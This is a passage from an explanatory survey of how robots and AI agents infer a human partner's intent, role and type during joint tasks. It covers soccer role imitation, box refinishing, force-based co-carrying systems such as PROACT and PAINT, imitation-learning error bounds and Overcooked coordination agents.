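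Both drivers can lead or both can follow, and the human can switch roles during the encounter. The researchers assume that people tend towards the role that complements the other driver's, so the car can plan movements that encourage the human to yield. The researchers tested the method only in simulation.

As in the box example, the update leaves the probabilities unchanged if both roles predict the same driving. The definition of a follower as a driver who prepares for the worst, and so stays out of the other car's way, does not work for heavy boxes. Whichever heavy box Alice approaches, the worst case is that Rob never comes, so preparing for the worst gives her no reason to join him. A model of the box task would have to define following as matching the partner's choice.

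When two partners hold the same object, force provides further evidence about who leads. In *DTRT* (2025), the robot leads while the person applies almost no force, and the person takes the lead by guiding the robot around an obstacle. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (2025), the robot instead uses a time-varying measure of the person's stubbornness to decide when the person would take the lead.

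### Roles that pass between players

A division of subtasks is easier to see than leadership, because it affects where people go throughout the task. In *Coordinated Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Le, Yue and colleagues (2017) trained a model to infer such roles without labels while it learned to imitate the defence of professional soccer teams. They trained one policy for each role, such as left defender, instead of one for each named player.

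Tying a policy to a role rather than a named player has two advantages. The policy for defending on the left can be trained on recordings from many teams, since every team has someone in that role, whereas a policy tied to one player could be trained only on that player's games. Roles also allow for players swapping positions. If the left defender runs forward and a teammate drops back to cover, the policy for defending on the left should now apply to the teammate.

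The method alternates between estimating roles and training policies, much as BTIL alternates between intents and policies. It uses a hidden Markov model to estimate which role best explains each player's path. It then trains a policy for each role, runs the policies together for a short stretch, and uses the resulting paths to update the model of roles. The stretches get longer as training proceeds, so that each policy learns to handle its own mistakes and its teammates'.

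To match players with policies, the method gives each role to exactly one player. Suppose player 1's path has probability 0.6 under the left role and 0.4 under the right role, while player 2's path has probability 0.9 under the left and 0.1 under the right. Both paths fit the left role better, but only one player can have it. Putting player 1 on the right and player 2 on the left gives 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, while the reverse gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. Player 1 therefore gets the right role because player 2 fits the left one so much better. The formula Le and colleagues use is more complicated than this product, but it enforces the same one-to-one match.

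They first tested the idea on four simulated predators that had to surround a prey, each from its own side. The learner had 1,000 games but no record of which predator covered which side.

| Predators | Games in which the prey escaped | Average steps to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2% | 18.3 |
| Imitators with learned roles | 8% | 22 |
| Imitators with arbitrary roles | 70% | 42 |

The imitators with arbitrary roles did this badly even though the researchers made their prey move last, which slowed it down. Without that help, they almost never caught it. The learner also had more than recordings to learn from, because a planning algorithm supplied the action an expert would take in each new situation the learner reached. Such corrections would be much harder to get from people.

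The soccer experiment had no such adviser. It used 7,500 sequences from 45 games, with up to ten defenders in each. Learning the roles substantially reduced the average distance between the model's players and the real ones. The imitation was generally worse for roles that players held less consistently.

In this model, a player's role depends on the player's own path and on the situation, including the ball and the opponents. Seo and Unhelkar point out that teammates' actions do not affect the probability of changing roles. The method could learn that Alice usually works on the left side of the room, but not that she goes there because Rob has gone right. Seo and Unhelkar suggest combining the method with BTIL, which lets a partner's actions affect the next intent. In their main text, they also describe the hidden roles in Le and colleagues' model as fixed over time, although the model allows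 players to swap roles during play.

A robot can also divide the work without learning a teammate's usual role. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the person is free to do any part of the task and the robot takes on activities to fit. A language model extracts preferences from the person's instructions, and the system tracks the person's activity from how their hands interact with objects. This suits a new teammate, about whom the robot has no history. But if the robot knew that Alice usually leaves it the right-hand bags, it could start on them before she had shown what she was going to do.

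### Grouping people into types

If people fall into a few groups, a robot can learn the groups in advance and then only has to identify which one a new teammate belongs to. Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues tried this in *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2015), using an industrial robot that holds a box while a person refinishes the box's surface. The person brushes one side, and the robot has to move and tilt the box to suit them.

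Fifteen people provided demonstrations by specifying both their own actions and the robot's. An algorithm then sorted the demonstrations into types without labels. It describes each type by a table θ of the probabilities that one action follows another, and assigns each demonstration to the type that makes it most probable:

type = the z that maximises the product over j of θ_z(action j | action j − 1)

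The algorithm is a version of expectation-maximization that assigns each demonstration entirely to one type. It then recomputes each type's table by counting the actions in the demonstrations assigned to that type, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. The researchers chose the number of types by finding the point where adding another no longer made the groups much tighter. This gave four types, which differed in whether the box moved left or right and whether it was tilted and lowered.

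Next, they used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward for each type. The method describes every box position by a list of features φ and calculates their expected discounted total under a policy:

μ(π) = E[Σ over t of γᵗ × φ(state at t)]

It looks for a reward whose best policies produce nearly the same totals as the demonstrations of that type. The robot can then use that reward to plan its own movements, which it could not do with only a table of action frequencies.

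With a new person, the robot does not know which reward applies, so it keeps a probability for each type of person and chooses actions that do well on average across the types. Sometimes the best action is to wait. Suppose the robot earns 10 points for moving the box to the right place, loses 10 for moving it to the wrong place, and loses 1 for waiting one step, which reveals the person's type. If it waits, it can then move the box to the right place, for a total of 10 − 1 = 9 points. If it is 80% sure of the type and moves at once, it earns an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points, so it should wait. Moving at once is better only if the robot is more than 95% sure.

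The researchers tested the method on 36 new people and analysed the results for 30. They excluded two people who had left part of a questionnaire blank and four others, chosen at random, to keep the groups equal. Each participant worked with three versions of the robot, from four standing positions. In one version, the participant told the robot how to move. In another, the robot used types and rewards that an expert had written by hand.

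| How the robot chose its actions | Average completion time | Standard deviation | Average time the person was idle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken commands | 107.4 s | 33.0 s | 89.8 s |
| Types and rewards from an expert | 111.4 s | 8.9 s | 92.9 s |
| Learned types and rewards | 102.8 s | 8.3 s | 85.2 s |

The differences between the averages were not statistically significant. The learned version was significantly faster than spoken commands at two of the four positions and slower at a third, where a few simple commands were enough. Its advantages were clearer in how people experienced it. They agreed more strongly that the robot anticipated their actions with the learned version than with spoken commands, and they found the learned version more responsive than the expert-built one. Completion times also varied much less between people than with spoken commands, which helps a factory plan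 its work. Some participants still preferred to stay in control.

Each person's preferred box position depended on where they stood, so the same person could belong to a different type at each position. The types are therefore not lasting personal styles. The robot had to learn what the leader wanted but not who was leading, because the design of the task set the roles. A later summary of this line of work, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2017), classifies the study as one with a human leader and a robot assistant.

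### When a type changes

The 2015 method assumes that a person's type stays the same throughout each demonstration. The experiment did not test what happens when it changes, but a demonstrator who switches preferences partway through would still be assigned to a single group, mixing both preferences into that group's table and reward. Because the learner assumes that type is constant within a demonstration, it also cannot estimate how often people change.

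The mistake becomes more serious when the robot tracks a new person, because old evidence then outweighs new evidence. The same thing happens when Rob wrongly assumes that an intent is fixed. If ten choices in a row have pointed to type 1 and Alice then switches to type 2, Rob needs ten equally strong choices pointing to type 2 just to return to even odds.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), which covers agents that must work with unfamiliar teammates, reports that methods that sort teammates into types typically assume a teammate's type is constant. It also describes an exception that uses a neural network to detect changes over time in how well each type fits.

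Later systems allow for change as they track a partner. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) groups partners' strategies and weighs the groups with a fixed-share algorithm, which keeps some weight on strategies that currently predict badly so that their weights can rise quickly if their predictions improve. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (2026) considers a robot that shares a workspace with a partner whose type may switch once. The robot estimates the partner's type, the probability that a switch is happening now, and the partner's next action. The study judges safety by the conditions in which detection works worst, because a robot can detect switches well on average and still miss most of them in a particular situation.

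The more often Rob expects Alice's role to change, the less he can use what he learned in one run to predict the next. A sensible model would let her intent change every few steps but her role only rarely. Her role may also change because of how Rob behaves, for instance if she learns that he never gives way.

### When the objective is not shared

All the inferences about Alice's role so far assume that she wants every box at the flag. Without that assumption, her refusal to join Rob at the left box could mean either that she is leading him to the right box or that she does not care whether the left one ever moves. Her first choice fits both explanations, so Rob needs to see what she does after they deliver the right box. She will come back for the left box if she is leading and shares the objective, but not if she wanted only the right one.

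*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* treats this as a decision about which goals are worth pursuing with a given teammate:

worthwhile goals = own goals ∩ (teammate's goals ∪ goals one agent can achieve alone)

The symbol ∩ means "in both sets" and ∪ means "in either set". Suppose Rob wants to move a light bag and two heavy boxes, A and B, while Alice wants only boxes B and C moved. Rob's worthwhile tasks are moving B, because Alice wants it moved too, and moving the bag, because he can carry it alone. He could make a mistake by helping with C, which gains him nothing, by waiting at A for help that will not come, or by settling for the bag when Alice is willing to help lift B.

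In one of the study's two simulated tasks, two agents each receive a reward of 1 if they meet at a corner that both value, while an agent that goes to the centre receives 0.2 alone. Neither can move again after reaching one of these squares. Leaving aside travel time, an agent should therefore try the corner whenever it thinks the chance of the other coming is above 20%. If joint work brings a much larger reward than solo work, a robot can be right to wait for a partner who will probably not come.

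In the harder, fruit-collecting task, the study's method, GRILL, chose worthwhile goals more than 90% of the time, whether the agents shared all, some or none of their goals. However, it missed opportunities to cooperate slightly more often than the methods it was compared with. In the corner task, when the agents had no goal in common, every method sometimes went to a corner, and a standard reinforcement learning method chose the correct square less than 30% of the time.

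Each agent also received a noisy signal of its teammate's goal. When the signal was clear, learning to predict the teammate's actions raised the average reward in the fruit task by only 5.5%. The gain was 95.2% with the noisiest signal and 142.6% with no signal. Watching a teammate is therefore most useful when nothing else reveals their goals, as in the box task, where Alice and Rob cannot talk. But the teammates in these experiments were simple programs with fixed goals, and a person may give up on a box halfway through.

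## What can be inferred when human and robot carry a real object?

In the box task, Alice and Rob choose a box before either of them touches it. Once they have lifted it, she is almost certainly heading for the flag, so Rob has to infer which way she wants to go round an obstacle, how fast, and where she wants to turn. Her intent is now a direction, a speed and a rate of turning, which can take any value and change within a fraction of a second, so a list of five targets can't express it.

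*Toward Seamless Physical Human-Humanoid Interaction* (Cardona, Kumbhar and Artemiadis, 2025) reviews how researchers define intent when people and robots are in physical contact. At the lowest level, intent is the movement or force a person wants next. The next level is a goal, such as turning left or handing over the object, and the highest is a plan or a preference. The box experiments dealt with goals, but many systems that carry real objects infer only the next movement.

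The evidence also changes when Rob and Alice carry a box together. On the grid, Rob could tell Alice's steps from his own, but the box has only one motion, which they both cause.

### Force as evidence

Alice pushes the box to move it, and Rob can use the same push as evidence of where she wants it to go. If a sensor in his wrist measures the force he applies, and he knows the box's mass and acceleration, he can calculate her force. For a box held clear of the ground, the horizontal forces satisfy:

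Alice's force = mass × acceleration − Rob's force

Suppose Rob pushes the box forwards with 10 newtons (N), about the weight of a litre of water, and it moves at a constant speed. Since the box isn't accelerating, Alice must be pushing backwards with 10 N. She may want to stop, or she may only want to go a little slower than Rob. If he eased off, she would push less, even though her intent had not changed. Her force reflects the difference between what she wants and what Rob is doing, so he has to allow for his own motion to interpret it.

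Cardona and colleagues point out that relying on force alone also tends to make a robot respond late, because it learns what a person wants only after the person has made an effort.

Friction can completely hide a person's push from the robot. *Context-aware collaborative pushing of heavy objects using skeleton-based intention prediction* (Solak, Lahr and colleagues, 2025) studied a person and a robot arm sliding a 36 kg box across a table. Overcoming friction took about 80 N. If the person pushes with 50 N, friction cancels the push, so the box stays still and the robot's sensor registers nothing. Once the box slides, the sensor reading mixes the person's push with friction.

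The researchers therefore put motion sensors on the person's body. A neural network used half a second of posture data to predict whether the person would push, pull or do neither a quarter of a second later, and it was right 93.4% of the time. But the roughly 250 pushes and pulls in the data came from the same two people who then tested the robot, so the network might do worse with other people.

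### Predicting the next movement

A robot can also extrapolate from motion without using force. Townsend, Mielke and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Human Intent for Physical Human-Robot Co-Manipulation*, recorded 20 pairs of people carrying a long board that stood in for a table. One person in each pair led, using instructions shown on a tablet. In half of the trials, the follower wore a blindfold and neither person could speak.

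A neural network learned to predict the board's velocity and acceleration from the previous 0.75 seconds. It predicted 5 milliseconds ahead, added that prediction to its input, and repeated this 50 times to predict a quarter of a second ahead. The mean squared error was 0.02 (m/s)², or a typical error of about 14 cm/s. Adding force data made the predictions worse. Townsend and colleagues suggest this was because the measurements were noisy and each pair develops its own way of communicating through force.

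The study defines intent as how the team will move next, because it could not separate the intents of two people holding one object. Nobody has to label the data, since the recording already shows how the team moved. But the network predicts what the pair does, not what either person wants. If the leader pulls left and the follower resists, the board may move straight ahead, and that is then the correct prediction.

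A carried board can't change speed much in a quarter of a second, so some of the network's accuracy probably comes from momentum. Townsend and colleagues compared the network with a polynomial fitted to the recent motion, but not with the simpler assumption that the board would keep its current velocity. The network also predicted well when a person carried the board with a robot, although the robot did not use the predictions. *Human-robot co-manipulation of extended objects* (2020) describes a later experiment in which people worked with robot controllers based on data from human pairs.

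### Acting on the prediction

Yang and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Learning from Humans for Proactive Assistance in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport*, predict further ahead and use the prediction to guide the robot. Their system, PROACT, learned from recordings of 31 human pairs carrying a 27 kg stretcher-like object along set routes. It predicts the object's twist, which is its velocity in three directions and its rotation about three axes.

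The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It takes as input the object's position, orientation and twist over the past three seconds, along with points on the route ahead. The route specifies where to go but not how fast or at what angle to hold the object. The model predicts the twist at each of the next 20 steps, which cover one second. The robot acts on only the first step, and the model makes a new prediction 0.05 seconds later.

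To let the person overrule the prediction, PROACT adds a second velocity that depends on the force at the robot's gripper:

target velocity = predicted velocity + yielding velocity

new yielding velocity = old yielding velocity + (force − D × old yielding velocity) × time step / M

M acts like mass and D like drag. For straight-line movement, Yang and Mavrogiannis set M to 2 and D to 25. Under a steady 10 N force, the yielding velocity grows until drag balances the force, at 10 / 25 = 0.4 m/s. So if the model predicts 0.5 m/s forwards and Alice pulls back with 10 N, the target velocity falls to 0.1 m/s. When she stops pulling, the yielding velocity fades within a fraction of a second. Another controller turns the target velocity into movements of the arm and wheeled base, and keeps the base away from obstacles.

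Yang and Mavrogiannis first tested the predictions on 22 runs by two human pairs in a room with a different layout. The model was more accurate than two alternatives at every prediction length they tried. One alternative, constant twist, assumed that the object would keep its current motion. It predicted translation about as well as the model did, but rotation less well. The model's advantage on rotation may come partly from the route, which it had and constant twist did not. Yang and Mavrogiannis made the route by averaging the paths people had taken, so it already showed roughly where they would turn. The other alternative was a planner that had the route but no data about people. Its errors were comparatively large because it moved too quickly towards the goal and kept too close to the route.

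Six members of their research group, none of whom had used the system before, then carried a 3.75 kg container with the robot through a small room with several turns. Each completed 18 trials, six with each of three controllers, without being told which one was running. The compliant controller set the predicted velocity to zero, so the robot moved only when pushed. The planning controller used the velocity from the planner, and PROACT used the velocity from the learned model.

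| | Compliant | Planning | PROACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials completed | 36 of 36 | 35 of 36 | 35 of 36 |
| Average time | 20.1 s | 18.8 s | 17.5 s |
| Average force at the gripper | 13.4 N | 9.3 N | 8.2 N |
| Interaction work | 115.4 J | 59.2 J | 47.1 J |
| Average acceleration | 0.50 m/s² | 0.84 m/s² | 0.84 m/s² |

Interaction work is the sum of force times movement at the gripper, whichever partner is pushing the other. PROACT reduced it by 59.2% compared with the compliant controller and by 20.4% compared with the planning controller. Most of the first reduction came from moving along a known route, which does not require a model of people. The planning controller did this and reduced the work by 56.2 J compared with the compliant controller, and the learned model reduced it by another 12.1 J. That further reduction is smaller than the spread between users (standard deviations of 13.3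 J and 16.6 J), and Yang and Mavrogiannis report no significance test. However, PROACT needed the least work both when the robot went ahead of the person and when it followed behind.

All three controllers needed less time and force when the robot was behind. Yang and Mavrogiannis suggest that people may be less uncertain about what the robot is about to do in that position, so the person's inferences about the robot may matter as well.

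The trials also showed that a robot's own motion can distort the evidence it uses to infer its partner's intent. The gripper held the container with soft suction cups, which could produce false force readings and make the robot oscillate. The model then received this oscillation as part of the object's recent motion, and its predictions may have reinforced it. The planning controller had the same problem. The robot lost its grip once with the model and once with the planning controller, both times after such an oscillation.

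Yang and Mavrogiannis gave PROACT the route and assumed that the person and robot already shared an objective, so PROACT does not infer a destination. If Alice wanted to pass a pillar on the other side, PROACT would still receive the original route, and she would have to push contrary to its predictions until someone changed the route.

### Following without demonstrations

A robot that only has to follow may not need recordings of people at all. Cao, An and colleagues (2026), in *PAINT*, trained a four-legged robot with an arm to help carry a load by applying random forces to the load in simulation. They define intent as the horizontal force and turning torque that the partner applies. The robot has no force sensor, so it estimates both from its arm joints:

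torque from outside = torque needed for the observed motion − torque from the motors

If the robot's mass, posture and motor torques are known, any force they don't account for must come from the load. Cao and colleagues show that this outside force is then locally identifiable, provided the arm stays in a suitable posture. A neural network learns to estimate the force by training on simulated examples in which the true force is known. With 0.08 seconds of joint data, its average error was 3 N for a 2 kg load and 8 N for an 8 kg load. Training rewards the robot for moving at 1 m/s for every 40 N of force, so an 8 N error corresponds to a 0.2 m/s difference in speed.

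A robot may be able to identify the force a person applies but not the reason for it. A person who leans on the load to keep their balance on a staircase can produce the same force as one who wants to speed up. When several robots share a load, each one can estimate only the combined effect of everyone else's forces. This estimate was enough for teams of up to four robots to carry loads in simulation, and for two real robots to carry a box with a person. But PAINT cannot detect or plan around obstacles, so a robot using it can follow its partner into a wall.

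Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *COLA*, trained a humanoid robot to carry objects with a person without estimating intent as a separate quantity. In simulation, a moving support replaced the person. One policy learned to carry with full information about the object's motion, and a second learned to copy the first policy's actions using only the robot's own body sensors. The robot follows when its velocity command is zero and otherwise leads at the commanded velocity, so it does not infer who should lead.

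When following, the robot starts to move once the force on its palm exceeds about 15 N. It treats weaker forces as disturbances to its balance, so it may ignore a gentle push that a human partner would understand. In simulation, its average velocity error was 0.11 m/s, compared with 0.24 m/s for a version that explicitly predicted the intended movement. That version also lacked a layer of learned corrections, so the comparison does not show that explicit prediction is worse. The user study also provides limited evidence, because its 23 participants rated videos and did not carry anything with the robot.

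### From a push to a goal

Force can also help a robot choose between known destinations. In *Recognizing Intent in Collaborative Manipulation*, Rysbek, Oh and Žefran (2023) asked pairs of people to carry a tray to one of three goals, spaced 40 degrees apart as seen from the start. They privately told each participant which goal to head for and whether they could give it up, or simply told them to follow. These instructions labeled each person's intent without interrupting the task, although the researchers had to correct some labels when people deviated from their assigned goals.

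One of their measures is the power directed at each goal:

power towards a goal = force × speed × cos(angle from force to goal) × cos(angle from velocity to goal)

If someone pushes with 10 N straight at the middle goal and the tray moves that way at 0.5 m/s, the power is 5 W towards the middle goal and about 2.9 W towards each of the others. Gripping and walking also add forces, so the goal with the most power may not be the one the person wants. Rysbek and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on 85% of their 619 interactions. Using 0.3 seconds of data, the best one reached an average F1 score of 0.77 across the three goals. It scored only 0.68 on the middle goal, which was close to both of the others and straight ahead of the participants at the start.

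*Simultaneously learning intentions and preferences during physical human-robot cooperation* (Van der Spaa, Kober and Gienger, 2024) used much less data per person. A person and a robot arm moved a clothes hanger between three supports. The robot had to infer which support the person was heading for and learn their preferred way of getting there, for instance whether they lowered the hanger before or after moving it sideways. It was given the supports, the points in between and the possible actions in advance.

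The robot estimates the destination with the same kind of Bayesian update as Rob, assuming a 95% chance at each step that the person keeps the same goal. It learns the preference by inverse reinforcement learning. After each run, it uses the hanger's final location to adjust its estimate of the person's reward, so that the path they took scores higher for that destination. This resembles labelling a run by its outcome and has the same weakness: when participants turned back halfway, the robot handled the change during the run but afterwards attributed the whole run to the final destination.

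Like the robot that held a box for refinishing, this robot can do better by waiting when it is unsure. It loses 1 point for a wrong action but only 0.33 for waiting when it could have helped, so at a fork where two supports are equally likely, it lets the person move first.

In a study with 24 people, the robot had nine short runs to learn from each person. In most runs, it took at least as many correct actions as a robot that repeated what the person had last done in the same situation. Participants also found the task significantly easier with it and felt that it supported their intentions better. But the total force they exchanged with the robot in each run was not lower. Van der Spaa and colleagues think this may be because the robot moved in straight lines, which people found unnatural. People can therefore end up working against a robot's movements even when it has inferred the right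 destination.

*TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) infers instructions from pushes on a robot arm that is already carrying out a task. A push lasts between half a second and two seconds and can mean one of five things: change your path, keep further away, slow down, stop, or switch to the other of two targets. After training on part of a set of 500 recorded episodes, the network identified the instruction with an average F1 score of 0.90. It most often confused "change your path" with "keep further away", because people push sideways for both.

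To interpret a push, the network needed to know what was around the robot. With only the force and the robot's speed, its score fell to 0.58 for the instruction and was 0.52 for choosing the target, barely better than the 0.50 for guessing. When Song and colleagues added the distance to the edge of the workspace and the directions of the two targets, these scores rose to 0.84 and 0.89. The same push to the left can mean "switch targets" if the other target is on the left and "go round" if it is not. In 250 further episodes with new layouts, the full network scored 0.87 because it represented each push relative to the direction of travel, while a version that used fixed room coordinates scored 0.61.

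The systems differ in what they infer largely because they start from different information.

| Work | What intent means | Given in advance | Data | What the system infers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Townsend and colleagues | How the pair will move next | No route or destination | 20 human pairs | Motion over the next 0.25 s |
| Yang and Mavrogiannis | How the pair will move next, including turns | Destination, route and obstacles | 31 human pairs | Motion over the next second |
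| Cao and colleagues | The partner's force and turning torque | That the partner leads | Random forces in simulation | The current push |
| Du and colleagues | No separate quantity | Who leads, and the velocity if the robot does | Simulated carrying | The next motion, implicitly |
| Van der Spaa and colleagues | The support the person is heading for | Three supports, the points between them and the possible actions | Nine runs per person | A destination |
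| Song and colleagues | One of five instructions | The instructions and two possible targets | 500 episodes, plus 250 for testing new layouts | An instruction, and a destination if it is "switch" |

Rob could in principle combine these methods by inferring Alice's destination from a short list, having a planner turn it into a route, and using a model like PROACT's to predict how she will move along it. None of these experiments tested that combination. If Rob chose the wrong destination, the motion model would receive the wrong route, and Alice would have to push against him to correct it. *Constraint-Aware Intent Estimation for Dynamic Human-Robot Object Co-Manipulation* (2024) estimates both the goal and the desired motion more directly, from the person's physical guidance, without a force sensor.

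## What do too few demonstrations leave unknown?

To infer Alice's destination, plan a route and predict how she would move along it, a robot would need data for each step, and people would have to produce most of that data. More recordings of the same kind would clear up some of what Rob can't tell about Alice, provided they included new situations, rarer intents or more people.

### How much of the task the data cover

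BTIL's policy table for the box task has 194,940 rows, one for each combination of situation and intent. In some of their tests with simulated teams, Seo and Unhelkar trained BTIL on 20 runs of up to 200 steps each, for a total of at most 4,000 steps. Even if every step fell on a new combination, these runs would cover only 2.1% of the table. All 200 of their training runs together could cover no more than 20.5%. For combinations that don't appear in the training runs, BTIL has only its uniform prior.

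Low coverage does little harm if people rarely enter the missing situations. How often a new run enters an empty row is a more useful measure than coverage. A developer can estimate this by taking out one run at a time and counting the steps it spends in combinations that no other run visited. If a 68-step run spends 10 steps there, the learner has no data from other runs for about 15% of the steps, even though 98% of the table is empty.

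### How small errors grow

That estimate holds only while people choose the steps. Once a learned policy chooses them, its errors compound. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, explain how the damage adds up. Suppose a policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step and never gets back on track after the first one. Over H steps, the expected number of lost steps is:

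lost steps = ε × H + ε(1 − ε) × (H − 1) + … + ε(1 − ε)^(H − 1) × 1

If the policy has a 1% chance of a mistake at each step and never recovers from one, it loses about 19 steps in a 68-step run. If it recovered after each mistake, it would lose less than one. Without recovery, a run twice as long raises the loss to about 62 steps. As long as mistakes are rare, the loss grows roughly with the square of the run's length. Such losses help explain BTIL's poor score when it controlled the team.

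Rajaraman and colleagues prove that no learning method can avoid this growth in the worst case. With |S| states and N demonstrations of H steps, the gap between the learner's score and the demonstrator's can be proportional to |S|H²/N. Letting the learner practise for N runs and query the demonstrator for what to do along the way doesn't improve the worst case. In a state it has never visited, the learner has no information about what the demonstrator would do or where each action leads, so its choice is arbitrary.

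The formula is a poor guide to how many runs to collect. For the box task, it guarantees nothing without millions of runs, because it allows for a demonstrator who visits far more states than people do when they carry boxes along a few sensible routes. But it does show that the worst-case gap halves with twice as many runs and quadruples when the task is twice as long.

### Rare behaviour and few people

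A small data set can also miss an intent. An intent that occurs in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of being absent from 20 runs and a 10% chance of being absent from 44. In the box task, one possible intent is to put a box back where it came from. If Alice does this and the learner has never seen it, it will probably explain her steps by a more familiar target. Rare sequences of intents can be missing too, and the developer's statements helped ADACORL with these.

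More steps from the same people may not reveal what other people do. If none of the 33 participants in Seo and Unhelkar's experiment had used a certain strategy, up to about 9% of the population could still use it, since 5% of samples of that size would include no one who used a strategy that common.

The number of people also limits how well Rob can estimate ordinary habits. Suppose he wants to know how often people turn left at a certain spot. With m people and n steps from each, the variance of his estimate is:

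variance = B / m + W / (m × n)

B is the variance between people's habits, and W is the average variance of single steps around a person's own habit. Say people turn left 50% of the time on average, but their individual rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then B is 0.04 and W is 0.21.

| Data | B / m | W / (m × n) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps from one person | 0.04 | 0.0002 | 20 points |
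| 100 steps from each of ten people | 0.004 | 0.0002 | 6.5 points |
| One step from each of ten people | 0.004 | 0.021 | 16 points |

A thousand steps from one person show that person's habit very precisely, but that person may be unusual. One step from each of ten people gives a better estimate of the average. The formula treats each person's steps as independent, but consecutive steps usually resemble each other, so extra steps from the same person add even less than the table shows.

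Even if Rob knew the average exactly, Alice's own rate would typically differ from it by 20 points. Only data from her own steps can reduce that error. Rob therefore needs to start with data from many people and then add data from Alice.

When researchers test a model, it also matters whether the test runs come from people in the training data. Seo and Unhelkar divided their human data by run, and each participant recorded two runs of the box task. If they chose the training runs at random, about two thirds of the test runs came from someone who also appeared in the training data. The model's accuracy with strangers might then be lower than the reported 80% to 86%. Holding out all the runs of some participants would measure that accuracy directly.

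### What can stand in for data

A model of how the task works can partly substitute for more demonstrations. Rajaraman and colleagues show that when the learner knows exactly where each action leads, the worst-case gap can be reduced from |S|H²/N to |S|H^1.5/N. Their algorithm copies the demonstrator in recorded states. In other states, it tries to choose actions that make the states it visits resemble those the demonstrator visits. For a 68-step task (H = 68), the new rate is about eight times smaller, ignoring constants.

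The result assumes that the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state, which people don't. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) shows that the growth with run length can't be improved in general. If the demonstrator is also optimal, run length stops mattering in at least one special case, a task with three states and a reward only at the end. For Rob, what happens after his action also depends on Alice, so even a perfect simulator of the room and the boxes would leave out the part he is trying to learn.

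Shared features let a learner apply what it has seen in one place to another. Suppose Rob describes Alice's situation only by where her target is relative to her. A seven-by-seven room has 13 × 13 = 169 possible relative positions, so 4,000 steps would give about 24 examples of each on average. Combining examples from different places assumes that she walks towards a box two squares to her left in the same way wherever she is. That assumption fails if Rob is standing in her path, unless his position is one of the features.

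Rob could also learn a reward and plan from it. If he learns that Alice wants to reach her box quickly and dislikes squeezing past him, he can work out her likely path from a corner where nobody has stood. To do this, he has to assume that she plans reasonably well and that his list of features includes whatever she cares about.

Finally, Rob could learn from many other partners first and adapt to Alice when he meets her. This assumes that she resembles some of them.

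### Training on simulated partners

Programs can play those other partners, which removes most of the need for human recordings. Much of this work uses versions of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes, and scores from different versions aren't comparable.

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* introduces TALENTS, which uses no human data in training. In one set-up, the researchers trained 24 simulated cooks with different preferences. A neural network learned to compress a cook's recent play into a short list of numbers and to predict the cook's next few actions from that list. The researchers grouped these lists into clusters, each representing a strategy, and used the network to generate new partners from each cluster. They then trained TALENTS with these partners, giving it the cluster each partner came from.

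With a new partner, it has to work out the cluster. After each of the partner's actions, it updates the weight w of every cluster c:

new w(c) = (1 − α) × w(c) × P(action | c)^η / total + α / K

Here K is the number of clusters, and the total normalizes the weights to sum to one before the last term is added. The learning rate η controls how strongly a single action counts. With η = 1, this is essentially the update Rob uses for Alice's intent, with α as the chance of switching. When the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without α failed to adjust and scored lower in the second half.

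TALENTS averaged 842 points with 12 new simulated partners in an open kitchen, while the next best method averaged 574. But in a kitchen that strictly divides the work, TALENTS scored 57 and a simpler agent scored 79. The researchers think that practice with weak partners gave TALENTS too few successes to learn from. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same weakness in an earlier version with different training partners, which scored 28 against 70.

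The researchers also recruited 119 people, who each played three four-minute rounds with different agents. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either of the other two agents. The researchers had to slow the agents down because people take only three or four actions per second, while the game allows ten. They note that TALENTS can adapt only to people who behave somewhat like its training partners.

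Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, used 16 simulated partners, including some that played badly because they had not finished training. Their agent has two levels. The upper level picks one of five or six skills, and the lower level follows it until the agent ends it. To keep the skills distinct, training adds a reward for how far a skill's action probabilities differ from the average over all skills. For two skills used equally often, this reward is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 if one always goes left and the other always goes right, and zero if both do the same thing.

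In a test with 24 people, the agent scored higher than an earlier two-level method in all five kitchens, for example 118 against 80 in one and 35 against 20 in another. Ahmad and colleagues report improvements of 22% to 47%, but the improvements calculated from their listed averages are 30% to 75%. They report neither the spread between participants nor a significance test for this comparison.

In these two studies, the agents practised in the kitchens where they would later play. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both the partner and the kitchen in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained a group of agents to play with copies of themselves in automatically generated kitchens, and saved versions from early, middle and late in training. A new agent, CECP, then practised in many kitchens with six of these agents and their earlier versions.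 It also learned to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on what the partner does.

CECP was tested with unfamiliar partners and goal positions in a simpler task, where two agents must meet at the same goal. It scored about twice as much as an agent trained on varied positions but only with copies of itself. Then 73 people played a short game of Overcooked with each of six agents. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, although four of them had trained in the two kitchens used and CECP had not.

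Training with more varied partners does not guarantee a better agent. One of CECP's lower-scoring rivals trained with more varied partners than CECP did (0.43 against 0.30 by Zhang and colleagues' measure). That rival trained in one kitchen at a time, so the variety of kitchens may have mattered more than the variety of partners.

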